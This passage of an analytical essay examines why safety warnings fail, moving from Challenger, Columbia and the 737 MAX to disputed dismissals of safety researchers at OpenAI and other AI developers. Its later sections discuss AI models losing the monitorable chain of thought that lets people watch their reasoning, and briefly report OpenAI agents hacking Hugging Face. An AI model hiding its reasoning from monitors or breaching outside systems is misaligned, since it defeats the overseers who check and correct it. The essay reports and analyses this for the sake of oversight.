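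The memo also did not circulate widely. Boisjoly's boss stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", and Marshall officials said after the accident that they had never seen the memos in which the task force expressed alarm. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told the commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

Miller and Ray worked at Marshall and wrote to their own managers, so secrecy can't fully explain why their warnings failed. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that information about the joints had reached all levels of shuttle management. The committee blamed the accident more on years of poor technical decisions than on poor communication.

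Thiokol also had little financial reason to hurry. According to an analysis cited by Dunar and Waring, the company could earn up to 14% of its contract's value for low costs and prompt delivery, but at most 1% for safety. To get more money for the task force, Thiokol would have had to admit that its design had failed.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was below 30°F. Thiokol's engineers presented charts to Marshall by teleconference and plainly recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

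The people who doubted the warning used the harshest language that evening. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy later said people had taken his remark out of context, and that he was objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

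Thiokol's managers disagreed about how much Hardy's reaction mattered. Robert Lund, the vice president to whom Boisjoly had written in July, said it made him wonder what he had missed. His superior, Jerald Mason, said it made little difference to him. The House committee concluded that Marshall's initial response had led Thiokol's managers to discount their engineers' concerns. A powerful listener's tone can therefore lead others to discount a warning, even a calm one.

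Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so a firm refusal would probably have stopped the launch. But Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights and a colleague sketched the joint, until both saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection, and when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

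Allan McDonald, Thiokol's project director, was at the launch site and kept arguing. He called one of Mulloy's technical arguments "asinine" and said he wouldn't want to defend the launch to a board of inquiry. According to the Rogers Commission's chronology, officials told him it was not his concern. They did not tell the launch director, who later testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to please a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains that the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of failure between layers of an organisation "structural secrecy".

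A different warning became softer as it passed from person to person. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad could damage it. The head of its shuttle division told his managers at the site to make sure NASA knew Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them told NASA that Rockwell could not "100 percent assure" safety, then dropped the "100 percent". A NASA engineering director said this didn't sound like Rockwell's usual objections. The Rogers Commission found the warning ambiguous, although the House committee thought Rockwell had conveyed its uncertainty properly.

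### The reversed burden of proof

NASA normally required a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that the engineers that night had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not ready. Lund said he had fallen into the same way of thinking, and that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The engineers could not have proved it, because O-rings had held on earlier flights and nobody had flown in such cold.

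Changing who has the burden of proof can matter far more than changing how a warning is worded. Suppose a company demands 95% confidence from whoever has to prove their case. If the release team must prove that a system is safe, any chance of serious danger above 5% stops the release, but if the warner must prove that it is dangerous, only a chance above 95% does. An engineer's estimate of 20% would stop the release under the first rule but not the second, and rewording the warning wouldn't change that unless the engineer exaggerated the risk.

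Marshall's managers rejected this account of the evening. Mulloy said they had kept to their normal roles, and Dunar and Waring report that the managers wanted hard data before overturning a judgement in place since the second shuttle flight. An organisation needs some standard of evidence, or any vague worry could stop its work. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

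The data Boisjoly needed did exist. The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, a simple chart of all the flights would have helped Boisjoly much more than gentler or harsher words.

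### Columbia and the email that stayed a draft

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing 81.7 seconds after launch (NASA, 2013). During the flight, engineers tried to get photographs of the wing from outside agencies. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

Bob Page, who led the team examining the launch footage, took the first request for images of Columbia to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. Rodney Rocha, an engineer at Johnson Space Center, emailed a superior to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* reports that Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped an approach to the Defense Department after she found nobody with a formal requirement for the images.

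On 22 January, Rocha drafted a much stronger email but never sent it. In it, he called the decision not to seek images "bordering on irresponsible", mentioned NASA's posters urging staff to speak up about safety, and added, "Yes, it's that serious" (*Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003)). The Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* reports that he gave a printed copy only to his direct boss, though other accounts mention several supervisors.

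A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that Rocha had apparently held back his email because of its tone, while Rocha told the investigation board that he didn't want to jump the chain of command. Both explanations may be true, but they suggest different remedies. A colleague could have helped him tone down the draft in ten minutes, but an engineer who feels obliged to defer to his managers needs an accepted way to go past them.

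Rocha's milder messages hadn't worked either. The board listed eight missed opportunities to learn about the damage, beginning with an unanswered email from Rocha, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003). Nobody can know whether the strong email would have worked better.

The burden of proof was again reversed. The engineers had to show that they needed images, but they couldn't show how bad the damage was without them. On 24 January, they acknowledged great uncertainty in their analysis but still indicated "no safety of flight issue". A later NASA presentation calls that verdict wrong and says equivocal emails in the following week caused more confusion. The hedging had made it easy for managers to keep the reassuring conclusion and overlook the doubts.

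Ham had also said there was little anyone could do about damage during the flight. If that had been true, photographs would have had little value. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible. A warning may therefore fail because the listener sees no way to act on it. In that case, the person giving it should describe a remedy.

### Boeing's questions, insults and written warnings

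Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published many of Boeing's internal messages in its investigation, which ended in 2020.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer sent colleagues a polite email asking whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS vulnerable. Boeing kept the single-sensor design, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction, and the fault the engineer had asked about later proved fatal.

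Other employees were much ruder. One wrote in 2017 that "clowns" had designed the aircraft under the supervision of "monkeys". But the employee wrote this in a private chat with a colleague and didn't ask for anything to be done, so the fact that the design didn't change is no evidence about how managers respond to rude warnings.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, emailed the general manager of the 737 programme, who had the power to act. He described exhausted workers and production mistakes, and recommended stopping the line. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. The email was blunt but respectful. Pierson testified that when they met, he told the general manager that the military had halted operations over less, and the general manager replied that the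 military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board.

Boeing said it had taken Pierson's concerns seriously and that they were unrelated to the crashes. The House committee criticised Boeing's response to him but traced the crashes mainly to MCAS, mistaken assumptions about pilots, commercial pressure and weak regulation. An accident that follows a warning doesn't prove the warning right. Pierson may have been correct about the factory even if its problems caused neither crash.

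### Did schedules decide the outcome?

The House committee that investigated Challenger found that NASA's aim of 24 flights a year had pressured the whole agency and contributed directly to unsafe launches. Columbia's managers also faced a deadline for a flight to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. The Columbia board described the pressure as intense in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's new version of the A320.

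Pressure alone can't explain which warnings failed, though. On the day of the Challenger teleconference, NASA had called off the launch because of crosswinds. That was the mission's fourth postponement, so officials could evidently accept a delay. NASA had launch criteria for the weather but none for the temperature of the joints, so officials could follow a rule to stop a launch for wind but would have had to persuade others to stop one for cold.

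An AI developer could therefore decide before testing begins how many failures of a stop command would delay a release. The engineer who found four failures in fifty would then only have to report the number. But such limits work only if managers respect them. Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint after serious O-ring damage in 1985, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger.

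Schedule pressure and the burden of proof probably reinforced each other. A deadline gives managers a reason to demand proof, and the demand lets them refuse a delay without denying that a risk exists. The tone of the warnings is a weaker explanation, because managers set aside Miller and Ray's severe memos, the Boeing engineer's polite question and Rockwell's hedged objection.

### False alarms and warnings that people heeded

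Dunar and Waring object that the Challenger investigations "tended to read history backwards". Investigators knew which part had failed, so they could find every memo about it. Marshall's managers had also seen years of successful tests and flights, and had to consider problems with many other parts. The House committee noted that NASA's internal communications carried so much information that people struggled to pick out what mattered.

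The foam that destroyed Columbia illustrates the difficulty. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on seven of the 72 missions with usable images, according to the board's count, reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Columbia's last flight was one of the seven, and the other six landed safely. An engineer who had predicted disaster each time would have been wrong six times out of seven. One in seven is still a terrible risk, but before the accident every flight known to have lost this foam had landed safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, had compared NASA's reliance on such records to Russian roulette.

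Accident reports also leave out most false alarms and successful warnings, much as the managers left out the undamaged flights. The three cases therefore show that plainly worded warnings can fail, but not how often they do.

A warning about a real danger can be partly wrong. In Columbia's last week, Rocha and a tyre specialist feared that an overheated tyre would explode and destroy the wing. The foam had in fact broken the wing's front edge, and hot gas entered there. A manager who correctly refuted the tyre theory would still have been wrong to conclude that the shuttle was safe.

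A 2006 warning at NASA was more clearly a false alarm. Before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, the agency's chief engineer and head of safety both formally voted against launching because they thought foam from the fuel tank was still too dangerous. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely.

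But one safe flight is weak evidence of who judged the risk better. Even if the objectors had put the chance of disaster as high as 1 in 50, they would have thought a safe flight 98% likely.

Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration, gave one of the best-documented blunt warnings to succeed. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate. In May 1961 she told the company in a letter that it had not been candid about reports of nerve damage and that it bore the burden of proving the drug safe. A company representative complained to her superior that the letter was somewhat libellous. Her superiors supported her, and by the end of the year doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed thousands of children abroad but never went on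 general sale in the United States.

Her letter was at least as harsh as anything Boisjoly wrote, and it offended its recipient. But the company couldn't sell the drug without her agency's approval, whereas Thiokol depended on NASA for business and Boisjoly depended on Thiokol for his job.

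## Dismissals that followed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety staff depend on the company for their jobs, as Boisjoly depended on Thiokol. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least five people who had warned it of danger. In each case, the reason that became public was something other than the warning, and the dismissed person disputes that reason.

| | Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, October 2026 |
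|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Foreign spies could steal OpenAI's secrets | Erotica in ChatGPT could harm users and children | People may lose the ability to monitor how AI models reason |
| Manner | Severe, and by his own account not always diplomatic | Unreported | Blunt, with no reported insults |
| Channel | Colleagues, executives, board members | Unreported | Colleagues, executives, a board member, outside researchers, social media |
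| Stated reason for dismissal | Leaking | Sexual discrimination | Mishandling sensitive information |
| The person's account | The memo to the board turned a warning into a dismissal | The accusation is false | The reasons were a cover for punishing safety work |
| What happened to the content | Board members questioned executives | OpenAI's chief executive defended the product | OpenAI endorsed their recommendations |

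### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He described his dismissal in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo the year before about the risk that foreign actors would steal OpenAI's algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He considered the company's security "egregiously insufficient".

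He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of executives, and most of them told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days, he learned that executives were very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed them about security.

On this account, the same memo was welcome until it reached people who could overrule the executives, which suggests that who received it mattered more than how it was worded. The comparison is imperfect because the security incident had made the subject more embarrassing by then, and the executives who objected may not have been the ones who had called the memo helpful.

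The human resources department then gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board. According to Aschenbrenner, someone from the department also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, so the department may have objected to the memo's content and tone as well as to his sending it to the board. "I probably wasn't at my most diplomatic", he told Patel, and he said he had probably been annoying at times because he kept bringing up security.

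The Information gave a different reason in April 2024, reporting that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says that in his case it was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and he says colleagues shared documents this way all the time.

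When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year schedule in 2023, which implied about the same date. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document. It objected, too, to his discussing AI policy with outsiders.

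He says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning for the leak if he had not already received one for the security memo. Executives may have resented the memo and used the leak to get rid of him, or the company may have followed the common practice of warning an employee for a first offence and dismissing them for a second. In either case, the memo contributed to his dismissal, because the first offence was telling the board about a danger.

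If OpenAI had a hidden motive for dismissing Aschenbrenner, it could have been doubt about his loyalty rather than anything he wrote about security. Before the dismissal, a company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. About 95% of staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer, but Aschenbrenner had not.

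OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about the interview. More than a week later, the commentator Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the company was still silent, and cautioned that only Aschenbrenner's side was known. In July 2024, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. That contradicts what he says the company told him when it dismissed him, and neither side has published a record of the conversation.

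The memo led board members to question executives, but it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI improved its security as a result. Two months after losing his job, Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on the future of AI, and he later built a hedge fund on its ideas, according to Fortune (2025).

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. In October 2025, Altman announced a ChatGPT mode that would allow erotic conversations, and TechSpot reports that she spoke out against it. She was concerned about users' well-being and children's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026). The reports don't quote her objections or identify who received them, so the episode doesn't provide evidence about the effect of tone.

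OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency. Beiermeister said the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Aschenbrenner's warning and his alleged offence both involved sharing documents about safety, so it is easy to see how one could have affected the other. The discrimination complaint against Beiermeister has no such connection to her objection to erotica. She may have discriminated against the colleague and also been right about the product, or the complaint may have been mistaken without anyone at OpenAI wanting to punish her. The headline of Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* puts her opposition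 next to the dismissal, which can lead readers to assume that one caused the other. But a vice president of product policy objects to products as part of the job, so almost any dismissal would follow an objection to something.

In February 2026, Altman was still defending the planned mode as a way of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI also faced competition from Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Like many of the people who received the warnings described in the accident inquiries, Altman had a commercial reason to prefer his answer, but that doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the person who objected.

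### Three researchers and models that hide their reasoning

Since late 2024, OpenAI and its competitors have sold reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers can read these steps, called a chain of thought, to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on how useful this monitoring was and how easily companies could lose the ability to do it. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Hindustan Times.

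By summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni described the danger as making AI systems "much better at thinking inside their heads". All three researchers say they raised concerns inside OpenAI about such designs. Korbak also warned that METR would not get enough access to investigate the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Wang was mainly concerned about the speed of AI development, and she coined the term "pacing" for slowing it so that safety research could keep up.

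They were open about their views, and Zvi quotes several of their public posts from shortly before the dismissals. The warnings in them are blunt but don't insult anyone. Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so.

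The researchers gave their warnings through many channels. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal chat channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent it, without company secrets, to Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

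Greenblatt was also connected with OpenAI through METR, which had contracted him to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigation gave OpenAI good reason to let its staff talk to Greenblatt about the hack, but the company also wanted to keep its model designs from outsiders like him.

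### The leak inquiry and the reasons it produced

On 1 September 2026, The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak internally. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking the details and wanted to read what the researchers had written to him on Signal. They found that some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

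Each of them reports a different reason:

- Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He later described the complaint as contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing.
- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
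- Wang says that OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI also cited the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times reprinted, that the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so it is unclear what it did object to in Wang's case. Wang says she didn't share the email's contents with anyone.

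In context, Korbak's phrase "the way I communicated" seems to refer to the apps he used and perhaps what he disclosed, rather than to rudeness. The reasons that either side gave in October all concerned how the researchers handled information and which channels they used, and none concerned harsh or insulting language. The episode therefore offers little support for the idea that OpenAI dismisses people for being blunt.

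OpenAI explained the dismissals only in general terms. It first said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported the day the news broke. In its full statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express reproduces, OpenAI said the inquiry had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR, according to KJZZ, that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also referred to a "pattern of misconduct".

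These statements are vague but don't contradict one another. The three researchers have answered every accusation they say they know about, while OpenAI says there is something more serious that it won't describe. The researchers say they have also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the company never raised with them. Both sides could believe what they are saying if OpenAI dismissed the researchers for a reason it never gave them.

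The researchers strongly deny being the source of the September article. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they had no motive, because the leak undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. That is reasonable, but someone worried about opaque designs might have wanted the public to know about them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the article's reporters, and METR has since hired him.

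The three also disagree with OpenAI about the motive. Korbak believes that the company dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. In a post that Scripps News quoted, Balesni similarly attributed all three dismissals to their putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. But he also said part of him hoped it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case, OpenAI would have been wrong about the researchers without intending to punish anyone for a warning.

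### Agreement with people it had dismissed

On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They recommended that OpenAI preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, support open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers, and keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outsiders.

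An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In its public statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that preserving monitorability would require the whole industry, including OpenAI, to commit to it. It also said it was deeply sad about the outcome, praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas, and said it had "championed their voices".

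Zvi objects that OpenAI would have said it supported these recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. The company's next actions are therefore better evidence of its intentions. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive people. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

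Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One restriction directly affects internal warnings, because Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal.

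The researchers' main warning has also gained support. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits on how capable their models may become until people can monitor and understand them better, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Altman supported the idea. However, the proposal depends on competitors' agreement and may never take effect. OpenAI had also already released GPT-6 Astra, which it says is harder to monitor than its predecessors, by the time of the dismissals. Pachocki had publicly expressed similar concerns before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so it is unclear how much credit they deserve.

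OpenAI executives set aside an earlier warning, but the employees who gave it apparently kept their jobs. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman in which twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives recounted this exchange, citing The New York Times. No public report suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees. Within about a year of this exchange, executives endorsed the recommendations of people they had dismissed.

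### Why timing and praise prove little

The case that OpenAI's stated reason for the October dismissals was a pretext rests largely on timing. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), AIWI's founder, Koch, and his co-authors point out that Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, and that OpenAI's president signed a White House agreement on outside evaluation about two weeks later. Two days after that, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, including its technical contact for METR. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so.

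The sequence is striking, but it also fits the company's account. An employer can agree to show evaluators some information and still punish an employee who shares other information with them. The leak inquiry began after the article of 1 September, so any resulting dismissals would probably have come in late September or October, whatever the motive.

All three researchers were also prominent critics, which is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem. Suppose that one OpenAI employee in ten is as outspoken as they were. The chance that three employees chosen at random would all be outspoken is then 1 in 1,000. But an honest search for the leaker would have concentrated on people in contact with Greenblatt, and safety researchers who talk to outside safety researchers tend to have strong views on safety. If eight in ten of them are outspoken, the chance that all three would be is 0.8³,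 or about 51%. Even if a retaliating company would certainly have chosen three critics, that outcome is then only about twice as likely under retaliation as under an honest inquiry.

That calculation would change if OpenAI had reason to suspect other people and ignored them. A company can use a leak inquiry to retaliate if it begins with its critics and keeps looking until it finds a rule they broke.

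The disappearing messages are weak evidence too. Korbak says using them is basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, investigators would expect to find them on innocent researchers' phones almost as often as on the leaker's. Using them might still have broken a rule about approved apps or keeping records, but that would be a separate offence from leaking.

OpenAI's praise for the researchers is little evidence that it didn't retaliate, because it wrote the praise after dismissing them, when it had reason to deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated. Its earlier tolerance of criticism is better evidence. Korbak criticised OpenAI in public while he worked there, and according to the researchers' letter, 394 employees signed the July petition for slower AI development. No wave of dismissals is known to have followed. But a company might tolerate a petition and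 still want to remove the few people who speak regularly to outside evaluators. Past approval is also not a reliable sign of how executives feel later, since Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI promoted him a few months before it dismissed him.

A dismissal can also be retaliatory even when the employee broke a rule. An employee may have sent a document they shouldn't have, and the company may have dismissed them for it only because they had been a nuisance. To establish what happened, an outsider would have to know whether the employee broke a rule and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a quiet employee for the same breach. Courts have developed tests for such mixed motives, but applying them requires evidence that nobody has made public.

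| Open question | Documents that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Korbak or Balesni disclose confidential information? | Balesni's proposal as sent to Greenblatt; any surviving Signal and internal chat messages; the security team's findings on each person |
| Did they have permission? | OpenAI's rules on messaging apps and outside evaluators as they stood in August 2026; Balesni's authorisation; Korbak's instructions for the METR inquiry |
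| What did Wang do with the executive's inbox? | Her requests to the IT department; the inbox's access log; her message to the executive |
| Would OpenAI have dismissed a quieter employee? | The outcomes for everyone else whom investigators questioned, and for people who broke the same rules earlier |
| Did the warnings affect the decision? | Messages between the executives, security staff and human resources staff who made it |
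| Did Aschenbrenner's memo turn a warning into a dismissal? | The written human resources warning; notes from the dismissal meeting |
| Was the complaint against Beiermeister genuine? | The complaint and its date; the investigators' interviews and conclusions |

Internal messages from before the leak would be especially useful. If an executive had written in August that Korbak was too close to METR and had to go, the September inquiry would look like an excuse. Records of how OpenAI treated other people would be nearly as useful. If the investigators found disappearing messages on ten phones and the company dismissed only the three most outspoken owners, the messages would be a poor explanation for the dismissals. Retaliation against critics would seem much less likely if the company had dismissed all ten.

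Some of the evidence may no longer exist because the researchers' chats were automatically deleted. The missing messages could have helped OpenAI prove a leak or helped the researchers prove that they were careful.

OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish the rest. Zvi acknowledges that legal, ethical and practical reasons can prevent a company from explaining a dismissal even if it acted properly. But those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would refuse to tell the researchers themselves. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns, which it could do without revealing a secret to anyone new.

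The members of Congress who wrote to Altman on 29 October asked for some of the missing information, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to answer. Its answers could help, but they would still be the company's description of the evidence. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over the documents.

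### What colleagues concluded

Employees who stayed at OpenAI have to decide how to act without knowing why their colleagues were dismissed. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that everyone at the company would be "left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal in September could lead to sudden dismissal in October. Wang warned in a post that staff would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

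Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns and to talk to third parties. This is plausible, but it is second-hand, and people who stay in touch with a dismissed colleague are probably more worried than average. Zvi noted soon after the dismissals that current employees had not commented publicly. They may have been afraid, but they may also have believed OpenAI or not wanted to discuss a personnel matter. At least some staff kept talking anonymously, as Axios' November article on unreleased models showed.

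Even if the dismissals were justified, they could frighten other employees. Employees who hear only that OpenAI fired someone for a "breach of trust" can't tell what to avoid, so their safest response is to stop talking to METR. If they heard that the person was fired for using Signal, they could delete the app and keep talking to METR through approved channels. Vague explanations therefore discourage even behaviour the company wants.

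This matters more now that outside assessors work inside OpenAI. They can read code and test results, but they need employees to tell them which results are worrying and which tests nobody ran. Wang fears that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Assessors who hear no concerns might then conclude that there are no problems, like the committee that receives no reports because a manager has threatened the engineer.

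Clear rules would reduce the fear if employees believed the company would follow them. OpenAI could also measure the effect by comparing how many concerns employees raised, and how often they contacted approved evaluators, before and after October. The assessors could ask staff anonymously whether they had held anything back. A fall in the number of concerns would not by itself prove that people were afraid, because OpenAI might have fixed some of the problems they used to report. But if staff also said they had held concerns back, the fall would be hard to explain without fear.

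## Warnings at other AI developers, and warnings that changed decisions

OpenAI's stated reasons for the October dismissals concerned channels and information and did not mention insults. Google came closer to citing tone in December 2020, when it parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, and objected in writing to an email she had sent. The table compares her case with five others, including one in which the warning was a test result.

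| Case | Content | Manner | Channel | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Language models raise ethical problems; Google silences critics | Angry email; conditions for staying | Research paper, superiors, staff mailing list | Google ended her employment, then changed some practices she had criticised |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | An image generator makes sexual and violent pictures | Firm and mostly respectful | Managers, OpenAI, LinkedIn, lawmakers, regulator, board | Microsoft blocked some prompts but kept the product available |
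| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI, 2025 | Robots could fracture a human skull | Mostly unreported | Executives | Figure AI dismissed him |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | AI companies are racing towards disaster | Severe, with no reported insults | Social media, on resigning | Executives called for slower development |
| Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, 2026 | The model fell short of safety standards | A test result | Internal evaluation | OpenAI shelved the model |
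| Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Unreleased models may be too dangerous to release | Alarmed and anonymous | Axios | Both companies said they might slow down |

### Gebru's email and her conditions

Gebru had co-written a paper on the ethics of large language models, which are used to build search engines and digital assistants. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked her to withdraw it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said reviewers needed two weeks but received it one day before the deadline. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had waited two months for their comments. Both accounts may be true, since telling staff about a paper is different from submitting it for review.

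She then sent two emails, and Google responded to both. In the first, she set conditions for staying, including that she be told the names of everyone Dean had consulted about the paper. According to Dean, she wrote that if the conditions were not met, she would leave and agree on an end date.

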